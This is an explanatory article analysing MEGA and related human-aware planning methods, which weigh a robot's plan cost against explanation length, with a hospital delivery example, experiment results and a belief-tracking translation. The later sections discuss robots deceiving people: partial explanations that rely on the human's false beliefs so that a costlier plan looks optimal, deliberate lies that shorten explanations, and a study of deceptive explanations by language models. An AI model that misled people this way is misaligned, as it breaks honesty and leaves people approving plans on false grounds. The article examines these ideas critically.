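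To use this, the planner has to store the explanation length and deviation cost of each model it examines, instead of only the best model for one α. If the robot's radio link later deteriorates, the planner can lower α and recalculate the scores without solving new planning problems. In the hospital, it only needs to store two solutions: one correction with a deviation cost of 3, and two corrections with a deviation cost of 0.

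The paper justifies the claim slightly differently, saying that the search ends only after exploring every model that contains an MCE. However, the published pseudocode ends at the first model that passes the stopping test. The claim still holds because the remaining models cannot have a lower score. They may have an equal one, though, and the paper notes that balanced solutions need not be unique and that equally good ones may differ in how useful people find them. To choose between them, a designer would have to let the search finish all the models with k corrections.

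The same kind of argument confirms that raising α can never shorten the explanation. Suppose that, at some α, one solution has both a lower score and a lower deviation cost than another. Raising α adds less to its score than to the other's, so its score stays lower. As α rises, the planner can therefore only move towards plans that cost the robot less, which require longer explanations.

Some reasonable compromises never win at any α. Imagine a problem with three solutions:

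| Corrections | Deviation cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 10α |
| 2 | 6 | 2 + 6α |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first solution is best if α is below 0.2, and the third is best if it is above. No α makes the second best, because it beats the first only when α is above 0.25 and the third only when α is below 1/6. Someone might still prefer the second, for example because three corrections would be too many and a deviation cost of 10 would drain the battery. Any method that adds up weighted costs can miss solutions like this. The stored list does contain the second solution, so a designer could choose it from there.

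### Very low and very high values of α

The 2019 paper states that α = 0 gives the most explicable plan. With this value, the planner ignores plan cost and minimizes only the number of corrections. In the hospital example, it chooses South with {m}. It would make the same choice even if going by South cost 900, because that saves one correction.

"Most explicable" here means that the plan needs the shortest explanation, which is not quite the same as being closest to what the human expected. Suppose that North cost 4 instead of 6 and the human knew this. Correction n would then be enough to make North the human's cheapest plan, so North would tie with South at α = 0. But before any correction, the human thought that South was possible but expensive and that North was impossible. South is therefore more explicable by the same paper's definition of explicability, which compares costs in the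 human's uncorrected model.

The pseudocode also has a problem at α = 0. It excludes plans the robot cannot carry out only by giving them infinite cost, and at α = 0 the score multiplies that cost by zero, which is undefined. If a program treated the product as zero, M_H with no corrections would get a perfect score and the robot would set off for the blocked Middle corridor. The formal objective prevents this by requiring π to be valid in M_R, but an implementation has to either check validity explicitly or use a tiny positive α. In the hospital, α = 0.01 gives South with {m} a score of 1.03, which is still the lowest. A positive α would also make the planner prefer the cheaper of two plans with equally short explanations.

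At the other end, Chakraborti and colleagues state that setting α to |Δ|, the total number of differences between the two models, guarantees the robot's optimal plan with the shortest possible explanation. They argue that no explanation can be longer than |Δ|, so the penalty for deviating is high enough to make the planner explain instead. In support, they note that the penalty is positive for any plan that isn't optimal for the robot, but it also has to be large enough to make the planner explain.

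The best solution that uses one of the robot's optimal plans has a score of k, which is at most |Δ|. A solution with deviation cost δ scores at least αδ, even if it needs no explanation. If α = |Δ| and δ is at least 1, then αδ is at least |Δ|, and therefore at least k, so the guarantee holds. If δ is less than 1, the guarantee can fail.

The hospital example has four differences, so α = 4. With costs in minutes, South with {m} scores 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, so the robot chooses North, which scores 2. With costs in hours, the deviation cost of 3 minutes becomes 0.05, and South with {m} scores 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2. The robot now takes South, the longer route, even though only the units have changed.

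The condition α ≥ k/δ_min is sufficient in any unit of cost, where δ_min is the smallest positive deviation cost of any valid plan. In their paper on expectation-aware planning, Sreedharan and colleagues call the gap between the cheapest plan and the next cheapest the "optimality delta" and note that its exact value is hard to find. A lower bound is enough, however. If all action costs are whole numbers, two plans with different costs differ by at least 1, so the original claim is correct. If some costs are fractions, the designer can multiply all the costs by a number that makes them whole.

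The 2019 paper adds that any α at least as large as the length of the MCE would be large enough, but this length is known only after the search. The same condition on δ applies. In the hospital example, the bound k/δ_min is 2/3, which is higher than the real threshold of 1/3 because the bound also covers the case where South needs no corrections, and South actually needs one.

### Explanations shorter than the "shortest possible" ones

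The paper claims that MEGA can find shorter explanations than the earlier search for MCEs. This is possible because an MCE is the shortest complete explanation for a particular plan, and MEGA can choose a different plan.

Choosing the plan and explanation together can help even if the robot insists on an optimal plan. Suppose that going by South cost 6, the same as North, in both models. Both plans would then be optimal for the robot, but explaining North would still take both n and m, while explaining South would take only m. MEGA finds South with {m} for every α, with one correction fewer and no deviation cost. A planner that chose the plan first and then looked for an explanation would find this only by luck, because it wouldn't consider how hard each plan is to explain when choosing between them.

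In this narrower problem, the plan must be optimal for both parties, and the planner searches among such plans for the one with the shortest MCE. The textbook calls the solutions "perfectly explicable optimal plans". MEGA solves the problem whenever α is high enough for the guarantee above.

The other way to shorten an explanation is to accept a plan that costs the robot more, as in the original hospital example with a low α. In both cases, MEGA still returns a plan with an MCE for it. If a shorter explanation made the same plan optimal, that pair would have the same deviation cost and a lower score, so MEGA would have returned it.

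### Checking only one plan per model

Finding all optimal plans in step 3 can take a very long time. If a robot has ten separate jobs that it can do in any order at the same total cost, it has 10! = 3,628,800 optimal plans. MEGA may have to repeat step 3 for up to 2^|Δ| models.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore implemented a faster version, MEGA-approx, which considers only the first optimal plan the planner finds in each model. If the robot cannot carry out that plan, the search moves on to other models. The pseudocode in the 2017 preprint and the 2018 summary already scored just one optimal plan per model, although both texts claimed the algorithm would find the smallest possible explanation. In the 2019 version, the main algorithm examines all optimal plans, and the shortcut is presented as a separate, weaker algorithm. All of that paper's experiments use the shortcut.

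MEGA-approx can go wrong if the hospital has a fifth corridor, West, which costs 9, like South, and is blocked, though the human thinks it is clear. After correction m, the human has two optimal plans, South and West. The full algorithm checks both and gives South with {m} its score of 1 + 3α. If MEGA-approx finds West first, it checks only that plan, which the robot cannot execute, and skips this model. It will then give two corrections where one would have been enough, even at α = 0. Which plan it finds first may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the programmer listed the corridors.

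The paper lists two properties that the approximate version loses, the smallest possible explanation and the most explicable plan at α = 0. The promise of a minimal explanation at high α must go as well, since it depends on the first of these. Several useful properties remain:

- MEGA-approx always finds some solution if the robot's task has one, because every optimal plan in M_R is optimal for the robot.
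- Its plan is always optimal in the human's corrected model.
- If α is high enough, its plan is also optimal for the robot.
- One search still serves every α, although the planner can only choose between the solutions that the search noticed.

According to the textbook, the plan is perfectly explicable, but the explanation may be larger than necessary. Sreedharan and colleagues had already criticized both versions in their work on expectation-aware planning. They objected that the approximate version misses solutions and that the full version has to list every optimal plan in every model.

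Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that shortcuts from earlier work on model-space search would also speed up MEGA. One is the selection rule from their 2017 paper on model reconciliation, which first tries corrections that concern the robot's plan or the human's expected plan. The full algorithm can use this rule safely because it only changes the order in which equally long explanations are tried. Skipping the other corrections altogether would be risky, though. The MCE search can skip them because the plan it explains is fixed in advance. In MEGA, the best compromise may be a third plan that neither the robot nor the human would have chosen, and a correction that concerns only that plan would look irrelevant until it was tried.

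## Tests with a rover, a bartending robot and a rescue commander

All the experiments in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, the 2019 paper on MEGA, use MEGA-approx, the version that checks only one optimal plan in each model. On two standard planning domains, Chakraborti and colleagues measured how long the search takes and how many corrections the resulting plans need. They also had 27 people play a rescue commander to see when people ask a robot for an explanation.

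### An updated rover and a one-handed bartender

Both domains come from the 2011 International Planning Competition, and in both the robot can do more than its observer realizes. The rover once had to empty its store before collecting another sample, but after an update it can carry rock and soil samples together. A Martian who has been spying on it from a cave has learned an older, extremely cautious model. The Martian believes that whenever the rover collects a rock sample, it must also collect a soil sample and report it to the lander, and that it must send the soil and rock data for a place before taking a photograph there.

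Once the rover has driven to a spot with a view of its target, it really needs only one action to photograph it. The Martian expects six:

1. collect a soil sample;
2. send the soil data;
3. empty the store;
4. collect a rock sample;
5. send the rock data;
6. take the photograph.

If the rover takes the photograph immediately, a minimally complete explanation (MCE) contains six corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the rover may sometimes do better to go through the whole routine than to explain every correction to an impatient observer.

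Suppose every action costs 1. The routine then has a deviation cost of 5 and needs no corrections, so it scores 5α, while the single photograph with its explanation scores 6. The rover would therefore choose the routine over the photograph whenever α is below 1.2. This threshold varies between problems. In the preprint, Chakraborti and colleagues give six corrections as the maximum. On the rover problems they plotted, the planner chose the smallest MCE when α reached 1.

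The bartending robot has two hands, so it can pick up a shot glass and the shaker at the start and never put either down. Its onlookers assume, as the original competition domain does, that it needs one hand free to fill the glass, refill it or shake a drink. They therefore expect it to make a cocktail by filling the glass, pouring it into the shaker, refilling it, pouring again, putting the glass down and only then picking up the shaker. As in the rover domain, the robot chose plans that needed little explanation when α was low, and the explanations grew with α until they reached the smallest MCE.

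The objective guarantees that explanations never get shorter as α rises, so these plots mostly confirm that the program works as intended. They give little evidence of whether a real observer would prefer the routine or the explanation.

### Explanation sizes and run times

Chakraborti and colleagues then varied the number of differences between the two models, using three problems from each domain. Each cell below gives the number of corrections in the explanation and the run time in seconds.

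| Problem | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 0; 1.22 | 1; 5.83 | 3; 143.84 |
| Rover 2 | 1; 1.79 | 5; 125.64 | 6; 1,061.82 |
| Rover 3 | 0; 8.35 | 2; 10.46 | 3; 53.22 |
| Barman 1 | 2; 18.70 | 6; 163.94 | 6; 5,576.06 |
| Barman 2 | 2; 2.43 | 4; 57.83 | 6; 953.47 |
| Barman 3 | 2; 45.32 | 5; 4,183.55 | 6; 5,061.50 |

With ten differences, the robot could leave four to seven uncorrected. With two, the rover had to correct at most one, but the bartender always had to correct both. MEGA-approx may have missed some shorter explanations. The paper does not specify which value of α was used for these lengths, though this does not affect the run times.

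Run times grow mainly because each possible model is a new planning problem, and the number of possible models rises from 4 with two differences to 128 with seven and 1,024 with ten. The search examines more of these models when it needs more corrections. With ten differences, it examines between 57 and 176 different models if it stops at three corrections, and between 639 and 848 if it stops at six.

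This would explain much of the spread in run time among the rover problems. With ten differences, Rover 2 needed six corrections, while Rover 1 and Rover 3 each needed three. Rover 2 took 7 times as long as Rover 1 and 20 times as long as Rover 3. These counts apply if the search stopped at the explanation length in the table, as it would have with a high α. With a lower α, the search may have continued to longer explanations before returning a shorter one.

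The planning problems also differ in difficulty. Barman 1 needed six corrections with both seven and ten differences, but its run time was 34 times as long with ten. On the same assumption, the number of models rose only by a factor of 5 to 7, so each model must have taken about five to seven times as long on average. Barman 3 took roughly 35 to 42 seconds per model with seven differences, but only 6 to 8 seconds with ten. A single changed precondition can make it much easier or harder to prove that a plan is optimal. In their 2017 paper on explaining a fixed plan, Chakraborti and colleagues called the optimality check the biggest bottleneck.

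The 2019 paper describes MEGA-approx's run times as comparable to those of that earlier search, even though MEGA-approx has to find the plan as well as the explanation. With ten differences, the slowest runs take a little over an hour and a half for MEGA-approx and almost two hours for the earlier search. But MEGA-approx's slow runs come from bartending and the earlier search's from stacking blocks, so they don't show how much time choosing a plan adds.

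Chakraborti and colleagues also say that the times are within the bounds of the competition's track for optimal planners, but that track has traditionally allowed 30 minutes per problem, and three of the nine barman runs took more than an hour. They see an advantage in when the robot spends this time. The earlier search starts only when someone asks for an explanation, so the person has to wait for it, while MEGA has the explanation ready before the robot acts. The person may still have to wait for the robot to act, though, and 93 minutes is a long wait for a drink. Preparing in advance helps only if the robot knows the task and the human's beliefs early enough.

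### The price of complying in the rescue domain

For the rescue domain, the researchers prepared 12 maps of a damaged building. The robot had an optimal plan on every map, and on some it also had a balanced plan, an explicable plan or both. An explicable plan is optimal on the commander's uncorrected map, so it needs no explanation. The first two columns of figures below are the paper's averages. The deviation costs and scores are calculated from those averages, with an explanation length of 0 for explicable plans.

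| Plan | Mean number of corrections | Mean plan cost | Deviation cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 10.5α |

Full compliance almost triples the plan's cost. The balanced plan costs about 55 per cent more than the optimal one and needs 1.5 fewer corrections. It combines one correction with a deviation cost of 3, as going by South does in the hospital.

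The explicable plan has the lowest score when 10.5α is less than 1 + 3α, or α is below about 0.13. The balanced plan is then best until 1 + 3α reaches 2.5, at α = 0.5. Above that, the robot should take its optimal plan and give the full explanation. The first correction lowers the cost by 7.5 units and each further correction lowers it by only 2, so a robot that can send just one correction gets most of the benefit.

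These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the three averages come from different sets of problems. They cover 124 instances for the optimal plans, 25 for the balanced plans and 40 for the explicable plans. An instance seems to be one map shown to one participant, so the same map can count many times. According to the preprint, only six of the 12 maps had a balanced or explicable plan. If the routes on those six maps were longer than on the others, part of the apparent deviation cost comes from the difference between the maps. Each map also has its own thresholds, and a map without a balanced plan has only one, where the robot switches directly from complying to explaining.

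### Twenty-seven people as the commander

Participants saw the robot's route drawn on a map that they knew might differ from the robot's own. They were asked to judge whether the route was optimal or merely workable. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or skip the map.

Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and none for skipping. To discourage guessing, the researchers also told them they would lose 400 points if they accepted an impossible plan, though none of the plans was impossible. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

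Each person saw 12 maps. On six of them, the robot always followed its optimal plan, with an explanation of a randomly chosen type. On the other six, it might instead follow a balanced plan with a shorter explanation, or an explicable plan. Chakraborti and colleagues expected people to ask for explanations of plans that looked suboptimal on their map, and to ask less often about explicable plans. They expected people to ask equally often about balanced plans and the robot's optimal plans, since both look suboptimal until the robot explains them.

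The published comparison uses the two maps that had both a balanced and an explicable plan. The 27 participants gave 54 responses to these maps: 13 to explicable plans, 12 to balanced plans and 29 to the robot's optimal plans. When a plan looked suboptimal, people asked for an explanation about 75 to 80 per cent of the time, at similar rates for balanced and optimal plans. When the plan was explicable, they still asked in almost a third of cases.

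The authors attribute the unnecessary requests partly to the game, which rewarded caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. The scoring supports the first explanation. A wrong answer scored 70 points less than a right one, so giving up 5 points for an explanation was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a mistake by more than about 7 percentage points. The threat of losing 400 points made asking even more attractive. The highest bonus also required 540 points, which is what someone would score by asking about all 12 maps and judging every plan correctly. Someone who never asked and made one mistake would score 530. Outside the game, people might ask less often about a plan that already looks sensible.

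The second explanation matters more for the planning method, which assumes that people always recognize the optimal plan on their own map. People also made the opposite error, failing to ask about 20 to 25 per cent of the plans that should have looked suboptimal to them. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that the objective should also include the effort a person needs to analyse the plan and its explanation.

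### How much the study can support

Explicable plans probably reduce the demand for explanations. The gap between a third and three quarters is large and in the expected direction, but a third of 13 responses is only about four requests.

The finding that people respond to balanced plans as they do to optimal ones is much less secure. If nine of the 12 responses to balanced plans included a request, which fits the reported rates, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 43 to 95 per cent. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the responses as independent, and the same person may have given more than one. A substantial difference could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample. The chart's caption reads "no significant difference for balanced plans", but the paper reports no statistical test.

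A difference is also plausible because people may care how wrong a plan looks. Accepting an impossible plan carries a penalty of 400 points, so a cautious participant in the hospital example might well ask about North, which looks blocked, more often than about South, which only looks expensive.

The reported totals are also inconsistent. The 2019 paper gives 382 responses across all maps, but 27 people with 12 maps each can give only 324. In a 2018 report on the same participants, Chakraborti and colleagues describe the 382 as instances "that required explanations" and list the 25 balanced and 40 explicable instances separately, which would make 447. The preprint says that three maps had both a balanced and an explicable plan, while the 2019 paper says two. None of the papers explains these discrepancies. They may be counting or reporting errors, but they make it hard to know which responses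 the percentages are based on.

The study gives better support for explanations in general. According to the 2018 report, most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, even when the explanation showed only that the plan was workable. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But these results come from comparing the full list of differences, the plan patch explanation and the MCE, so they don't show whether people find a balanced plan with one correction easier to follow than an optimal plan with two or three. That benefit would justify the robot's extra travel. The researchers describe the study as "extensive" in the 2018 summary and "initial" in the textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues, and the second description seems more accurate.

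Participants also differed in how often they asked about plans that looked suboptimal. They seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest using such data to set α for each person. The request rate alone is not enough, because it measures only how readily someone will give up 5 points to settle a doubt. The researchers would have to offer people a choice between a lower-cost plan with a longer explanation and a higher-cost plan with a shorter one.

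## Balanced plans and partial truth

When the hospital robot goes by South and gives only the correction m (Middle is blocked), the human still thinks that North is blocked too, and so wrongly concludes that South is the best way to the ward. The planner depends on this false conclusion, because the plan must be optimal in M_H + E, and South is optimal there only while the human is wrong about North.

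### Why a compromise has no lasting explanation

A plan that is suboptimal for the robot has no monotonic explanation, the kind that survives any further true correction, and so it has no minimally monotonic explanation (MME). The argument is a deduction from the definitions:

1. An explanation E of a plan π is monotonic only if π is optimal in M_H + E′ for every set E′ of true corrections that contains E.
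2. The full list of corrections, Δ, is one of these sets, and M_H + Δ = M_R.
3. A monotonic explanation of π can therefore exist only if π is optimal in M_R.

Conversely, if π is optimal in M_R, then Δ is a monotonic explanation, because the human has nothing left to learn. A plan therefore has an MME exactly when it is optimal in M_R, so a balanced plan with a positive deviation cost never has one.

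In the hospital, three sets of corrections make South look best: {m}, {m, b} and {m, d, b}. None of them contains n, so once the human learns that North is clear, South cannot look best, whatever else they know.

The shortest explanation of North, {n, m}, can also fail, but the robot can repair it by adding b. The robot can always repair an explanation of its optimal plan by telling more of the truth, but doing so eventually makes an explanation of South worse.

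In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that any minimal explanation might count as a lie by omission, since it may rely on the human's false beliefs to stay short. This applies to both {n, m} for North and {m} for South. But the North explanation leads the human to a true conclusion, partly for a wrong reason, while the South explanation leads to a false one.

### The case for leaving things out

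Chakraborti and colleagues defend partial explanations on practical grounds: limited bandwidth, commanders too busy to follow every change to the map, and the chance to reveal new abilities gradually after a software update. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people also explain selectively, choosing which of many possible reasons are worth mentioning.

The first two reasons are strongest when the human has no other use for the missing fact. A commander who only wants a photograph may not care that the robot cleared rubble instead of using a newly opened passage. But if the commander later sends in a rescue team, knowing about the passage could save time. MEGA's objective doesn't account for how useful a correction might be to the human later.

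With gradual disclosure, by contrast, the robot eventually tells the human everything, and the human can then see that the earlier compromises were not the best plans. Suppose the robot gives correction m on Monday and n on Friday. On Friday the human learns that Monday's trip by South cost 3 units more than necessary. They may think that the robot found out about North only after Monday, or that it knew and withheld this. The planner can't predict which they will conclude, because M_H represents what the human believes about the task but not what they believe the robot knew at the time.

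### Approval on incomplete grounds

The main objection to these plans is that the person approves South because they think it is the best route. If they had known about North, they might have preferred to hear one more correction and get the supplies sooner. The designer made that choice for them by setting α.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) discusses a similar problem in medicine, where it is unclear what a patient is consenting to if the doctor holds back part of the truth. One of its examples is *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1 to 2 per cent risk of paralysis, even though the patient did not have to prove that they would have refused the operation. By the same reasoning, a robot could wrong someone by leaving out North even if they would still have approved South. A slightly longer delivery is much less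 serious than paralysis, so how much a robot should disclose probably depends on what is at stake.

Leaving out a correction also removes a chance to catch the robot's own mistakes. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a decision-support system that lets a person accept or reject each correction separately. In their firefighting example, RADAR explains that the commander must alert the fire chief before deploying rescuers and before deploying big engines. The commander accepts the first correction and rejects the second, and RADAR changes its own model and replans. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes reconciliation in which the user can also correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. But people can only reject corrections they hear. If someone has closed North since the hospital robot passed, a human who has heard only m has no reason to mention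 the closure, and the robot may rely on North for its next trip.

The simplest remedy is for the robot to say that its plan is a compromise: "South is not the optimal route, but it is quicker to explain." This stays true whatever the human learns later. MEGA could not produce this message, which does not correct any feature of the human's model. A designer could, however, add it as a standard message with its own penalty.

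If the message counts as one correction, South with {m} scores 2 + 3α, which never beats North's score of 2. The robot would do better to use the extra message to say that North is clear. In the collapsed building, the compromise can still be worthwhile because clearing the rubble saves two corrections. Clearing the rubble and sending the message scores 2 + αk, where k is the plan's deviation cost, while the robot's lowest-cost plan scores 3. The robot therefore clears the rubble if α is below 1/k, whereas without the message the threshold would be 2/k. A designer could also have the robot announce once, in advance, that it sometimes takes slower routes to keep its explanations short. One announcement would cover many trips, although people might forget it.

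The robot could also make a weaker claim, for example that no other plan would save more than a stated amount. If that amount is at least the plan's deviation cost, the claim has a lasting explanation, because the full list of corrections always qualifies. For South, the robot could claim that no other route would save more than 3 units. Correction m alone does not make this claim last, because a human who learns that the East door is unlocked will think that East would save 6. The claim does last with {m, b}, because the largest saving the human can then discover is 3, by taking North. The idea fits the doubts in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* about whether explanations need optimal plans.

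A third remedy relies on the human asking questions. *Truthful AI* (2021) uses the term "truthfulness amplification" for asking a truthful system whether something it said earlier was misleading or not fully true. The human could ask the hospital robot whether it knows of a lower-cost route, and an honest robot would have to say yes. The robot has nothing extra to explain unless someone asks. But people are less likely to ask when a plan looks optimal, and the correction is meant to make South look optimal.

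*Truthful AI* defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A robot that gives only correction m passes this test, so honesty in this sense does not prevent the human from drawing a false conclusion. The robot would fail the test if it added "South is my best route", because it does not believe that.

### Dropping the requirement of truth

Every explanation so far has consisted of true corrections. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that without this restriction, the robot can explain its plan with statements it knows to be false, which may make the explanation shorter or easier to follow. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* describes the idea in words, and their companion paper, *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, treats it more formally.

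The textbook describes the method as the same search through possible human models, except that it can now make any change, even to a feature the two models agree on, such as the cost of going by South.

The robot in this hospital gains nothing by lying. Suppose it tells the human that South costs 4. The human thinks Middle costs 5, so this one false statement makes South look best, if a changed cost counts as one correction. But the true correction m has the same effect and is just as short. For North, the truth takes two corrections, and no single falsehood would be enough, because it would have to both open North and make it look at least as good as Middle.

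Removing the truth requirement never lengthens the shortest explanation, because every true explanation is still available. Requiring truth, however, can make it much longer. If the hospital had ten corridors like Middle, all blocked but believed clear by the human, the robot would need ten true corrections to justify South. The false statement that South costs 4 would still be enough on its own.

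Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a similar case in a search-and-rescue team. A rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one, and their teammate asks why. To justify the route truthfully, the rescuer would have to mention several piles of rubble. They could instead make one false claim, that a certain door is blocked.

A short, true explanation may also exist. In the same scenario, the rescuer could accurately say that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part of the map, though the rescuer may not have thought about the route in those terms. The hospital robot could also say that all ten corridors like Middle are blocked. Part of the apparent advantage of lying therefore comes from counting facts one at a time, and lying would offer less advantage if the planner could express true summaries.

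Sreedharan and colleagues observe that telling the truth may be easier computationally because allowing lies enlarges the search space. In the hospital, even if the robot could lie only about which corridors are clear and whether the East door is locked, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible models instead of 16. If it could state any cost, the number of models would be unlimited. They suggest allowing only lies that remove features from the human's model, or only changes that people would find believable. However, a larger space does not always mean a longer search, because a search that tries short explanations first might find a single lie before ten true corrections.

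False explanations can also make later explanations longer. Suppose the robot goes by South today and by North tomorrow. If it tells the truth, it gives m today and only needs to add n tomorrow, which makes two corrections in total. If it claims today that South costs 4, it will have to correct that claim tomorrow and give both m and n, which makes four statements in total. The human may stop believing the lie before then, since they can see how long the trip by South takes.

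The robot may also be wrong about what is best. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a well-meant lie could have bad results if a sensor is faulty or the robot has overlooked something. They add that people might judge a teammate who lied much more harshly than one who made an honest mistake.

### Which lies people accept

Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed 147 people about the search-and-rescue scenarios on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group imagined lying to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to a human, and a third imagined lying to a robot. Participants rated each behaviour on a five-point scale.

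The false claim about the blocked door had the most support when the teammate was a robot, with about 60 per cent in favour. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, the positive attitudes disappeared in the other two groups but not in this one. Opinions were more divided about a different lie, in which a rescuer steers a teammate elsewhere by falsely reporting that an area is already clear. Whether the teammate was a robot made little difference to those opinions, and neither did whether the teammate would find out.

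The true summary was much more popular. Only 15 per cent of those with a human teammate objected to it, and more than half approved. Support was higher when a robot gave the summary to a human, and highest when a robot received it.

The textbook cites this study as evidence that lay people seem open to deception by a robot if it is guaranteed to help the team. That is a generous reading, because the strongest support was for lying *to* a robot. No group imagined being lied to, and the question about the blocked door described the lie as serving its purpose "more effectively", which may have encouraged people to agree. The results also come from imagined emergencies, so they are weak evidence about a hospital delivery.

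Chakraborti and Kambhampati worry about cumulative harm, an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok. A placebo works only if the patient trusts the doctor, and that trust is likely to fade as people learn that doctors use placebos. A robot that works with the same people every day could lose their trust in the same way, and they might then reject even its true corrections. The planning methods don't account for this because they assume the human accepts every correction.

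More recent evidence suggests that people can be too ready to accept false explanations. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial of explanations by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. According to the MIT Media Lab, deceptive reasoning made people more likely to believe false information than they were without AI, and it could be more persuasive than accurate reasoning. The trial studied misinformation, not robot plans, and people can often check a robot's claim themselves, for example by looking down a corridor. But if the result carries over, a designer can't count on people to notice when a robot's explanation is false.

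## Self-explaining plans: communication as an action

MEGA chooses a plan and a list of corrections, but sending the corrections is not part of the plan. The planner therefore can't account for the fact that the hospital robot may have a radio signal only in the storeroom, or that the human may learn some facts by watching. In *Expectation-Aware Planning* (preprint 2019, AAAI 2020), Sreedharan and colleagues turn each correction into an action that the robot carries out at a cost. They call the result a self-explaining plan because some of its actions explain the others. They also translate the problem into an ordinary planning problem, so the planner no longer has to search through possible human models.

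### The expectation-aware problem

An expectation-aware planning problem is the pair ⟨M_R, M_H⟩. A solution consists of a plan π and an explanation E, which may contain only corrections consistent with M_R. The solution is valid if:

- π is valid in M_R;
- π is valid in M_H + E.

The human has to believe the plan will work but may still think another plan would be better. Ensuring that the plan also looks optimal to the human requires an additional test.

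In the hospital, there are 4 × 16 = 64 ways to combine a corridor with a set of corrections, and 24 of them are valid. South is valid with all 16 sets, because it is clear in both models. North is valid with the eight sets that contain n. Middle and East are never valid, because they are actually blocked.

To choose between valid solutions, the planner adds the cost of the corrections to the cost of the plan. Let c be the cost of giving one correction. South with no explanation costs 9, and North with {n} costs 6 + c, so the robot should go by North if c is below 3. Giving m, d or b would only add to the cost, since none of them makes North or South possible.

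### Two versions of every fact

The translation has to keep track of what is true and what the human believes at every step of the plan. It does this in four steps:

1. For every fact p, add a second fact B(p), which is true when the human believes p. The hospital has seven facts (two for the robot's position, four for the corridors and one for the door), so there are now 14.
2. Rewrite every ordinary action so that its preconditions must hold in both versions and its effects change both.
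3. Add an explanatory action for each possible correction.
4. Add a start action, which sets up the two versions of the initial state, and a finish action, which checks the goal in both.

The new problem begins with a single fact, here called "ready", and its goal is a single fact, "done". These are some of its actions in the hospital:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects | Cost |
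|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ready | at storeroom, North clear, South clear, East door unlocked; B(at storeroom), B(Middle clear), B(South clear), B(East clear) | ready | 0 |
| Explain n | none | B(North clear) | none | c |
| Explain m | none | none | B(Middle clear) | c |
| Go by North | at storeroom, North clear; B(at storeroom), B(North clear) | at ward; B(at ward) | at storeroom; B(at storeroom) | 6 |
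| Finish | at ward; B(at ward) | done | none | 0 |

After the start action, the robot cannot go by North because B(North clear) is false. It cannot go by Middle either, where the belief holds but the fact does not. Once it has explained n, North's preconditions hold both in fact and in belief. The planner can find either "start, explain n, go by North, finish", with cost 6 + c, or "start, go by South, finish", with cost 9. An ordinary cost-minimizing planner can choose between them without a special rule for comparing travel with communication.

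Explaining n changes the human's belief directly, which is the simplest way to represent a correction to the initial state. Sreedharan and colleagues use such corrections in their rescue example, but the explanatory action they write out in full concerns a precondition.

Because explanations are now actions, a designer can restrict them like other actions. If the robot has a signal only in the storeroom, "explain n" can have the precondition "at storeroom".

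### Correcting beliefs about actions

If the human is wrong about how an action works, changing a believed fact is not enough. The planner has to change the conditions under which the human thinks the action is possible, or what they think it does. Sreedharan and colleagues use extra facts as switches, one for each feature of an action or goal on which the models differ:

- If only the robot's model has the feature, the switch μ⁺ starts off, and the explanatory action turns it on.
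- If only the human's model has the feature, the start action turns the switch μ⁻ on, and the explanatory action turns it off.

While a switch is on, the feature counts in the human's version of the problem.

The paper's example is a robot moving from point p1 to point p2. In the robot's model, this requires the robot to be at p1 and the path to be clear. The human knows about the action but thinks the robot can drive through any debris. Sreedharan and colleagues translate the action as follows:

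- **Preconditions:** the robot is at p1; the path is clear; B(the robot is at p1); if μ⁺ is on, B(the path is clear).
- **Add effects:** the robot is at p2; B(the robot is at p2).
- **Delete effects:** the robot is at p1; B(the robot is at p1).

The explanatory action for "moving from p1 to p2 requires a clear path" has no preconditions, and its only effect is to turn on μ⁺.

Going by North always required the human to believe that North was clear, because both models contained that precondition. Here the human's belief about the path matters only after the explanation. This correction makes the human harder to satisfy, so a planner that only has to find a valid plan will never include it. It helps when the human prefers another route through debris and the robot must rule it out.

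The effects of an action can have switches too. When the Fetch robot tucks its arm, the translated action always makes "crouched" true, but it makes B(crouched) true only if the switch for that correction is on. For a disagreement about the goal, the switch is in the finish action. Action costs have no switches, because Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the two models have the same costs. This version of the method therefore doesn't cover a human who thinks that going by North costs 60.

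Each difference adds one explanatory action and at most one switch. Going from four differences to eight would raise the number of possible human models from 16 to 256, but it would add only four explanatory actions to the translated problem. The planner may still have to consider many combinations of these actions, but it can use planners' existing general methods for estimating which actions bring it closer to a goal. Finding a valid solution is in the same worst-case complexity class as classical planning.

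*A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning*, a short summary of the work from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, calls the existence of such a translation perhaps the biggest surprise. *Planning with mental models*, a later journal article by Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024), presents self-explaining plans together with the trade-off between explicability and explanation, and again identifies avoiding model-space search as the main computational advantage.

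### Why the translation is correct

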